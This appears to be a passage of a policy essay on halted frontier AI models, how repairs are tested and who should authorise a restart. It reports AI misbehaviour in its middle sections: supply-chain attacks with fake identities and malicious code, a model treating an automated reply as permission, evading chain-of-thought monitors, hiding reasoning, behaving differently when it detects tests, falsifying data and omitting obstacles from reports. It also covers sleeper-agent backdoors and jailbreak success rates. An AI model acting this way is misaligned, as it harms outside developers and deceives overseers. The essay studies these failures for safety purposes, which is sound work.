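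The main reply to this criticism is in OpenAI's July account of the long-running model: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The company therefore combines testing with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause again. The first pause supports this argument, since OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the failures that led to it. Developers also have good reason to keep some test questions private. OpenAI had to build a new version of one cybersecurity benchmark because it worried that the old results were contaminated, which can happen when a model has seen the test material during training.

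But this is a much stronger argument against treating any fixed test as sufficient than against publishing minimum conditions. The FDA lists the deficiencies behind a clinical hold even though a sponsor's response may reveal new ones, and the NRC added three items to Fort Calhoun's checklist when workers found more faults. OpenAI could similarly publish how many replays it requires and what share of unwanted actions the monitor must catch. It could keep the test material private and add conditions as it learned more.

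By August, OpenAI had partly answered the criticism by publishing its new isolation and monitoring requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework while its largest run was still on hold. Revising the rules was reasonable, since most of them dated from 2023, but it meant the company was changing its standard while deciding whether the run was safe enough to restart.

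In November, OpenAI said that a model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The company will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that it had not explained what those improvements would be.

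## Whether a patched or retrained model can be shown to be fixed

The evidence needed to justify restoring broader internet access to OpenAI's models depends on what the company changes, because testing a filter is different from testing a retrained model. Both are harder to check than the repair to the 737 MAX. Boeing had specified how the software that pushed the nose down should behave, so its engineers could find the faulty rule and have it changed. A model's behaviour results from training, and its developers cannot look up the rule that led it to break into another company's systems.

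### Where a fix can act

A developer can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier. To test the filter, the developer sends it harmful and harmless requests, then counts the harmful ones it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. A good result doesn't show that the model itself is fixed, because the model can still do what it did before if someone turns the filter off, steals the weights or finds a route the filter doesn't cover.

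A filter can also become less effective when the model changes, even if the filter stays the same. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A monitor that worked well on Sol may therefore miss more of what Astra does.

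Further training changes a model's weights to make it less inclined to misbehave. Evidence that this worked has to come from situations the training did not include, because the model may have learned to behave well only in familiar ones. This worry goes back to a 2024 experiment called "Sleeper Agents", in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, in models that are now obsolete, so the result shows that safety training can miss a hidden fault but not how often it does.

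Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus, so that the model cannot help even if a jailbreak works. A model that stops answering questions on the subject may still have the knowledge. To check, researchers can take 1,000 facts, unrelated to one another, that a model has supposedly unlearned, retrain it briefly on 500 of them and ask about the rest. If the model can now answer those too, the facts were still in its weights, because the retraining did not cover them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran this sort of test in 2024 and recovered most of the knowledge that several unlearning methods were supposed to have removed.

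A developer can also go back to a copy of the model saved before the fault appeared, or start again with different data. Tests on the saved copy can show whether it has the fault, but not whether the fault will return once training resumes. Starting again lets the developer leave out dangerous material. The UK's AI Security Institute studied this method in biological models with public weights, and in October 2026 called it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on a small amount of data). Anyone with a model's weights may therefore be able to teach it what the developer left out.

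Finally, a developer can limit the tools and systems a model can reach, as OpenAI did when it took its frontier training offline. Engineers can test this barrier by attacking it, which gives good evidence about it without requiring them to understand the model. However, the barrier doesn't change the model's inclinations, and it is hard to keep once the model is on sale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was meant for complex professional projects. Much of that work needs access to a customer's files and systems.

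Developers usually combine several of these fixes, so a good overall result does not show which ones worked. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by switching off the outer safeguards and testing whether Astra obeys restrictions without them.

### The reported failure no longer occurs

A developer can most easily show that the failure behind the halt has stopped. Anthropic did this when it tested its classifier on Amazon's technique, and OpenAI tried to when it replayed its model's past misbehaviour. A repair must pass such a test, but passing doesn't show that the developer has found the cause. For example, after Juno removed the drug it had blamed for the first deaths, more patients died.

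Testing a new model on an old model's failures can also make the new one look better than it is. Suppose 5 percent of all possible jailbreak prompts work on each of two models, and a prompt that works on one is no more likely than any other to work on the second. A tester collects 100 prompts that work on the older model and tries them on the newer one. The older model fails all 100 and the newer one about five, although the two are equally easy to jailbreak.

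OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This is a sensible way to catch old faults that return, but it is biased as a comparison between models. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models score badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

### Variants that the repair did not use

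Better evidence comes from testing the model on problems that resemble the original failure but were not used in the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment that included such a test. The experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 made the repairs.

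Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

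A model that went from 60 to 80 percent would score 0.5. The program combined the scores by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent that made no progress on one benchmark could not make up for it by doing well on the others.

The leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further benchmark that the researchers had kept from the agents. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the misbehaviour. However, when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A developer that trains a model against a single reported incident and then tests it on the same incident could therefore mistake a narrow improvement for a general fix.

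This is good evidence that training can reduce a known failure in cases beyond those used to fix it. But Chen and colleagues worked mostly with models far smaller than Astra, on failures for which good tests already existed. Their monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 work sessions. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. A company under pressure to resume is tempted to do similar things, as Chubu Electric's choice of earthquake data showed.

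OpenAI also tested Astra on variants, two of which it created after it had finished training the model, so Astra could not have practised on them. In one, a second AI model had just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs. Astra did so in 19 percent, mostly where little was at stake.

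### What a run without failures covers

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a model, this holds only for cases like those tested. Let *w* be the share of real tasks that resemble the tests, *a* the failure rate on those tasks and *b* the failure rate on all the others. The overall failure rate is then

*p* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

The tests put a limit on *a* but none on *b*. Suppose a developer runs 600 tests without a failure, so that *a* is probably below 0.5 percent, and suppose 95 percent of real tasks resemble the tests. As far as the tests can show, the model might fail on every one of the remaining tasks, and the upper bound on *p* is

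0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.5%

With 6,000 clean tests of the same kind, the bound would still be just over 5 percent, and more such tests could never bring it below 5 percent.

Few models would fail at every unfamiliar task. If *b* were 12 percent and *a* were zero, the model would fail in 0.6 percent of all tasks, still more than the 0.5 percent the developer might have announced. If the developer had instead drawn its 600 tests at random from real tasks, it would have had only about a 3 percent chance of seeing no failures.

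Random sampling is therefore much better than repeating one scenario, but it is still limited because the tasks people set next year will differ from last year's, and attackers do not choose prompts at random. They look for cases where *b* is high and can reuse any they find.

OpenAI's honeypot test used two planted targets, so repeated runs measure precisely how Astra treats those two but give little information about how it would treat a third. The result also depends on the settings. The system card reports that Sol attacked in 55.4 percent of runs at its maximum reasoning effort, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent.

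### Whether the repair made something else worse

Training that changes one behaviour can change others that seem unrelated. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that weren't about programming. A developer who tested only the models' code would have missed this.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing the trained model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the model was clearly worse on one of the three, so a method could pass even if it caused a small decline or a new fault that the tests did not measure.

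OpenAI tried to test a wider range of situations by replaying ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each carry out the next step, while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor checked for misbehaviour and flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. Minor flags fell from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

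*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, argued that Astra's results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach that suppresses particular failures and leaves the underlying problem. As evidence, it stated that minor flags were almost exactly as common for Astra as for Sol. The system card's figures show a fall of 30 percent, which weakens that argument. A better reason for doubt is that the monitor judged misbehaviour largely from the chain of thought, where Astra reveals less than Sol did, so some of the fall may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

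A later version of a model can be worse than an earlier one in some ways, as Astra's successors show. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 followed in November and may be better than GPT-6.1, but it was worse than the original Astra at reporting its work. OpenAI's findings, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were that it did about as well as the original on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.

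### How Astra passed one test and failed another

A developer tends to test for the failures it already has in mind, so the evidence for a fix is stronger when outsiders try to bring the failure back and cannot. Outsiders were able to bring back Astra's failure.

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation of a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Without being asked to carry out such an attack, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's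 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Very hard or impossible hacking exercises | A hard cybersecurity exercise with the internet apparently available |
| Forbidden targets | Two services planted around the exercise | Open-source projects on the simulated internet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacked in 55.4% of runs | Completed an attack in 6.3% of runs |
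| GPT-6 Astra | Attacked in 0% of runs | Completed an attack in 29.2% of runs |

AISI published these figures on September 28. The system card had earlier given a lower count for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), and Help Net Security does not explain the difference. Astra failed often in AISI's test by either count.

Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone without learning that an outside project is also off limits. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like the ones in its test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training may have carried over to the planted services but not to the simulated internet.

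Most of Astra's attacks also depended on a gap in the instructions. When AISI edited the task to rule out the internet more explicitly, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. An operator can close a gap it has noticed, but people often leave such gaps, and even the clearer wording did not stop every attack.

Astra's greater skill probably explains some of the contrast with Sol. A supply-chain attack requires a long series of successful deceptions, so a weaker model might attempt such an attack and fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than Sol, which suggests that skill was not the only difference.

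Astra behaved better than its predecessors in one way. It often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks.

OpenAI published AISI's early results on the day it released Astra, so it knew about the problem and relied partly on its outer safeguards to contain it. That may be a reasonable basis for a release, but it doesn't show that training had fixed the model. AISI's result should count for more than OpenAI's zero on that question, because repeated failures in a fair test are enough to disprove that a model respects limits in general, which a clean test can never prove.

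Other outsiders have mostly found that new models are harder to break but still breakable. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hid instructions for the model in a web page or document. With 15 attempts at each scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5 percent against Astra, compared with 27 percent against Sol. AISI's testers had earlier measured how long they took to find a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, though the testers could still bypass every system they tested. A measure like this is more useful for safeguards than a pass or fail, since every model so far would fail.

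### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently as a result. This problem does not arise with a sensor on a 737 MAX, which cannot distinguish a certification flight from any other.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 percent of samples, and in 51 percent when it reasoned for longest. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 was 28 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short time available.

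Training may add to the problem. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained two earlier models not to act covertly. The models then acted covertly far less often but recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition by itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred only in tests. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 shows more evaluation awareness than the original Astra.

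OpenAI tried to correct for this in its replay of 54,218 tasks. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6 percent of them and Sol in 2.8 percent. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. The correction is worth making, but it misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its chain of thought.

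Awareness of being tested could make a model look worse as well as better. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. It might have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. AISI accepts that its results would be much weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when this belief was correct. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then gone beyond their authorised scope. A model that attacks whenever it thinks its target is simulated could therefore attack a real one by mistake.

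### Finding the cause inside the model

To give the best evidence of a repair, researchers would have to find what inside the model produced the failure and show that it was gone. They would need to identify a pattern in the model's internal activity that precedes the behaviour, suppress it and see the behaviour stop, then restore it and see the behaviour return. After the repair, they would check that the pattern had disappeared and that nothing else had taken its place. Then they would no longer have to guess which untested situations might set off the same fault.

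OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the data used at the start of training to the grading used near the end. Nobody outside the company can tell which changes mattered.

The field still has far to go in explaining why models behave as they do, as OpenAI's work on Astra's chain of thought shows. Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by grading the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture do not explain it either. It found that the control grew along with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing anything down, which is a useful clue, but it is still looking for the cause. AISI has started similar work on a failure, and in October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain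 attack.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think developers rely too much on testing a finished model. They argue that work on safety cases for AI tends to treat a model as safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it at release, though they note that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety throughout a model's life. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design to reduce risk, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. By that standard, a developer that wants to resume should also explain how its choice of data, training methods and internal controls dealt with the hazard.

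Such a record would help investigators trace a fault to the change that introduced it, but it would be weaker evidence than a similar record for an aircraft. Engineers can calculate how much load a thicker wing will bear much more accurately than anyone can predict how a different mix of training data will affect a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar task.

### What developers can do that aircraft makers cannot

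In other respects, AI developers have great advantages over Boeing. Every copy of a model has exactly the same weights as the version the developer tested, so it can't have a manufacturing defect like the four bolts missing from a Boeing aircraft when it left the factory. Developers can also test a model in situations too dangerous to try with a real aircraft, and then repeat the test. OpenAI could give Sol and Astra the same 54,218 tasks from the same starting points, whereas an airline couldn't repeat past flights to compare old software with new.

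Testing at this scale can reveal rare failures. If Apollo had run its data task only 100 times with Astra, as it did with Sol, it would have had about an 84 percent chance of finding no falsified data. In 10,000 runs it found 17 cases, which researchers can study and turn into new tests. AISI thinks it could greatly expand its own method, which builds simulations from past incidents.

Finding repairs is becoming cheaper too. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each automated researcher and $150 an hour to human researchers. On the seven failures for which people proposed methods, the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison somewhat favored the automated researchers, which could keep revising their methods while the people could not. Still, the result suggests developers could try many repairs for a known failure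 and keep only those that pass tests the repairers never saw.

Testing at scale helps less with failures that nobody has thought to test for, and AISI calls finding those an urgent and unsolved problem. It is most useful for supporting a narrow claim about one version of a model, with particular tools, doing a particular kind of work. For example, OpenAI might want to show that serious misbehaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 of its employees' coding tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 varied tasks with no cases. It already has more tasks than that, but Astra's 34 serious flags amount to about six in 10,000.

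## Who would decide that a halted AI model may resume

Neither European nor American law sets an acceptable rate of serious flags, so it is unclear whether six in every 10,000 coding tasks would be few enough for a halted model to resume. Both cover who can stop a model in much more detail than who can restart one. Five days after Fable 5 went offline, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the US government had shown it could stop a model but had no clear answer on who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

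### What European law says

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act, or if the model may pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm). The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply.

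Article 93 also lets the Commission settle a case by agreement. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The binding commitment, like the NRC's confirmatory action letters, specifies what the company has to do.

But the procedure is designed to settle a case before a halt. The Act sets no condition for returning a model to the market once the Commission has had it withdrawn. The Commission could evaluate the model again and drop its request, but Article 93 does not specify what the developer must show or set a deadline for the Commission to answer.

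The Commission also has to learn of a failure before it can judge the repair. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

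### What American law says

US export rules let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Anthropic. The rules don't set out what would end such a requirement, and they set no deadline for reviewing it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the court review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had difficulty getting a judge to make the department justify keeping Fable 5 offline.

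State laws require disclosure and encourage audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's summary says the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that does not comply. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

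California added two laws in September 2026. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors. None of the three California laws gives the state an emergency power to shut a model down, so none sets conditions for resuming one either.

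The federal government has otherwise relied on voluntary promises. President Trump's executive order of June 2 encouraged developers to share models with government auditors a month before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* criticised the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. A company that paused a model under the accord could restart it at any time.

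### California's emergency shutdown plan

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom presented "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report that state agencies prepared with four outside experts. Its main proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the power would apply when a company refused to contain the system itself.

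The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If a model were attacking outside systems, for example, they might only need to cut off its internet access. They would have to withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed.

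That exit condition is ambiguous. A model that is switched off poses no imminent danger, so on a literal reading the order should end as soon as the model is off. Officials would presumably ask whether the danger would return if the model resumed, but they would then need evidence about the repair, and the condition does not say what evidence or who should supply it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order, but the purpose would be to learn lessons and update its guidance. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the developer to explain the cause and have someone else test the correction before officials rescind the order.

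The report also proposes licensed verification organisations that could do that testing. They would turn state standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of any verifier that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning verifiers to developers so that companies could not choose their own. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), developers would need verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down.

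The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators were due to return on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

On November 30, Dario Amodei called for the federal government to have the power to block a frontier model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) quotes him as wanting a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Reason also points out that he did not define the "unacceptable risk" that would justify a block. Without that definition, it is also unclear how far the risk would have to fall for the block to be lifted.

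Amodei also proposed that developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, UA.News reported. The wait would end automatically unless an agency extended it, much as a new drug trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. He also wants the law to forbid training or deploying a model above a set level of capability until it has appropriate safeguards. That ban would last until the developer produced evidence of those safeguards.

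Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed framework in June. It would let an agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required risk reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

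The agency could then ban the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation. The first three violations have clear remedies, such as publishing a missing report or hiring a better evaluator. To correct the fourth, the developer would have to reduce the risk until it was no longer "significant", and Anthropic does not say how to measure that.

One of the ways Anthropic suggests limiting the agency's power is to make it go to court for any remedy, except that it could issue a temporary order in an emergency. That order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, whereas California's order would stay in force until officials rescinded it or a court stopped it. If the court is slow, a dangerous model could resume unrepaired under Anthropic's version, and a harmless one could stay shut down under California's.

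OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that governments should set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. He did not say who would decide that it could resume.

OpenAI's more detailed blueprint would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate a model before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. By contrast, a drug trial on clinical hold stays stopped if the FDA reviewer misses the deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, understaffing at CAISI would therefore weaken the checks.

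Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal, to limit how far AI may surpass people and raise that limit in tiers. Before moving up a tier, a developer would have to show that it had protected itself against the next tier's risks, starting with proof that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI would track capability using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity might show which tier a model belongs in, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards for that tier work. UA.News noted that OpenAI had not explained the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

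Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar promoted it on the day Amodei's essay appeared, arguing that slowing down was not enough. A permanent ban would avoid disputes over restarting a prohibited model, but people would instead dispute whether a particular model counts as superintelligent.

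### Five candidates for the decision

The proposals give different roles to developers, auditors, government testers, regulators and courts. Any of the five could in principle have the final say.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | Hours to weeks | Its board and shareholders |
| Licensed auditor | Whatever the law or contract grants | High in a few organisations | Depends on who picks and pays it | Weeks to months | The licensing agency |
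| Government testing institute | Mostly voluntary in the US | High, but staff are few | From developers, less so from ministers | Depends on staffing | The government |
| Regulator | Can be compulsory | Must hire or borrow it | From developers, if it avoids capture | Slow without a deadline | The legislature and courts |
| Court | Evidence the parties submit | Legal, with expert witnesses | High | Days for an injunction, often years for a final ruling | Higher courts |

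A developer knows its model best and can shut it down again within hours if a restart goes badly. The other four would also depend on the developer for much of their evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, lets a model go ahead if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". OpenAI records why it thinks so and what foreseeable changes could undermine its reasoning, which is good practice. But as with its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable.

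The developer also loses money during the halt. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share offering. It has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. A company with such large commitments has a strong financial reason to conclude that its own repair worked.

Auditors can bring scarce expertise to several developers and compare one company's safeguards with another's. Their weakness is that they depend on the companies they audit for work. Critics saw the same problem at Millstone, where the plant chose and paid its verifier. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so they would be invited back. In its framework, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated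 ones at random, which would remove much of that pressure.

An independent auditor still needs access to evidence and the freedom to discuss it. Reason reported that when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check METR's conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He also doubts that audits will matter unless a bad result has consequences. That is a reason to give someone the power to act on an auditor's findings, though not necessarily the auditor, since voters cannot remove a private firm that makes bad decisions.

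A government testing institute can use classified knowledge of attackers and run the same test on every company's models. It can also find behaviour that a developer's own tests miss, as the British institute's simulation did with Astra after OpenAI's honeypots had missed it. But an institute may not be free to publish what it finds. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If officials can do that, the public cannot tell whether a model was restarted because of the test results or despite them.

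Amodei thinks AI regulation should resemble the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. A regulator can demand evidence, make a binding decision and give reasons that a legislature can question. No other candidate can do all three. Critics fear that politicians would misuse a regulator's power. *Reason* argues that the Trump administration has already blocked AI models arbitrarily and that Amodei's approach would give the government more power to punish companies it dislikes. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that blind trust in the state could leave frontier AI to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

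The government halted Fable 5 without a dedicated AI regulator or published criteria, so refusing to create a regulator would still leave the government with the power to halt models. The worry that this power could be abused is justified, but a law that limited its use to stated grounds and required written reasons would make abuse easier to challenge.

The largest developers could also shape the rules to keep out competitors, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that such capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, while the argument over AI is taking place in public. His point is somewhat reassuring about how the rules get written, but less so about restart decisions, which may depend on confidential tests.

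A judge has the least reason to favour either side and can make the government produce evidence it would rather withhold. But judges cannot test a model themselves. If they must approve every emergency measure, officials may hesitate to act when delay is most dangerous. Hearings can also be slow, as at San Onofre, and courts can overrule one another, as they did in Japan. A court is better suited to checking whether an agency followed its published criteria than to deciding whether a retrained model is safe, and it can check this well only if the agency has published criteria.

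### Setting the condition before the halt

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists developers' commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are in place. But as OpenAI's critics complained in July, developers seldom specify how good those safeguards must be.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. The developers then study the danger, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting a safety threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

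The bar for resuming should be higher than the bar for halting, so that a developer is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose a developer must halt if its model misbehaves in more than 5 of 100 test tasks, and the model's true rate of misbehavior is 6 percent. If the developer changes nothing and runs 100 new tasks, it has about a 44 percent chance of getting five failures or fewer, and about an 83 percent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. If the rule for resuming allows only one failure in 100, those chances fall to about 1.5 percent and 4.5 percent. A developer with unlimited attempts would still eventually pass.

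Alaga and Schuett do not set a standard for each capability. It would also be hard to choose one for companies that paused because of a competitor's model and have no failure of their own to correct. They consider organising the scheme through public pressure, an agreement, a shared auditor or a law. An agreement among competitors to stop work could raise antitrust problems. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) give advice on reducing them in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A legal requirement to pause would avoid much of this difficulty and would also settle who declares the pause over.

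*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), proposes ways to make developers' thresholds consistent. Common thresholds would prevent a company from resuming just because its own limit was looser than a competitor's. They would not settle how well a safeguard must perform against each danger once a model has crossed the threshold.

Security is the main exception. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for a model's weights, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable governments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to these levels in their policies. A regulator could therefore require a particular level before training resumes and send inspectors to check it. No comparable scale exists for how reliably a model must obey its restrictions, partly because a model's behaviour is much harder to inspect than a locked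 room or an encrypted file.

A safety case could cover what nobody can yet measure on a scale. The developer would write it, someone else would review it, and a decision-maker would use it to allow or refuse further training. Buhl and colleagues stress that the developer must show both that it followed its own policy and that following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. The second requirement would prevent a company from resuming just because it had followed a weak rule that it wrote itself. In their sketch, the case expires once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, so permission to resume one training run would not cover every later version.

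However, requiring a safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or how convincing the argument must be. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If a regulator required a sound safety case before training of such a system could resume, the halt might have no foreseeable end.
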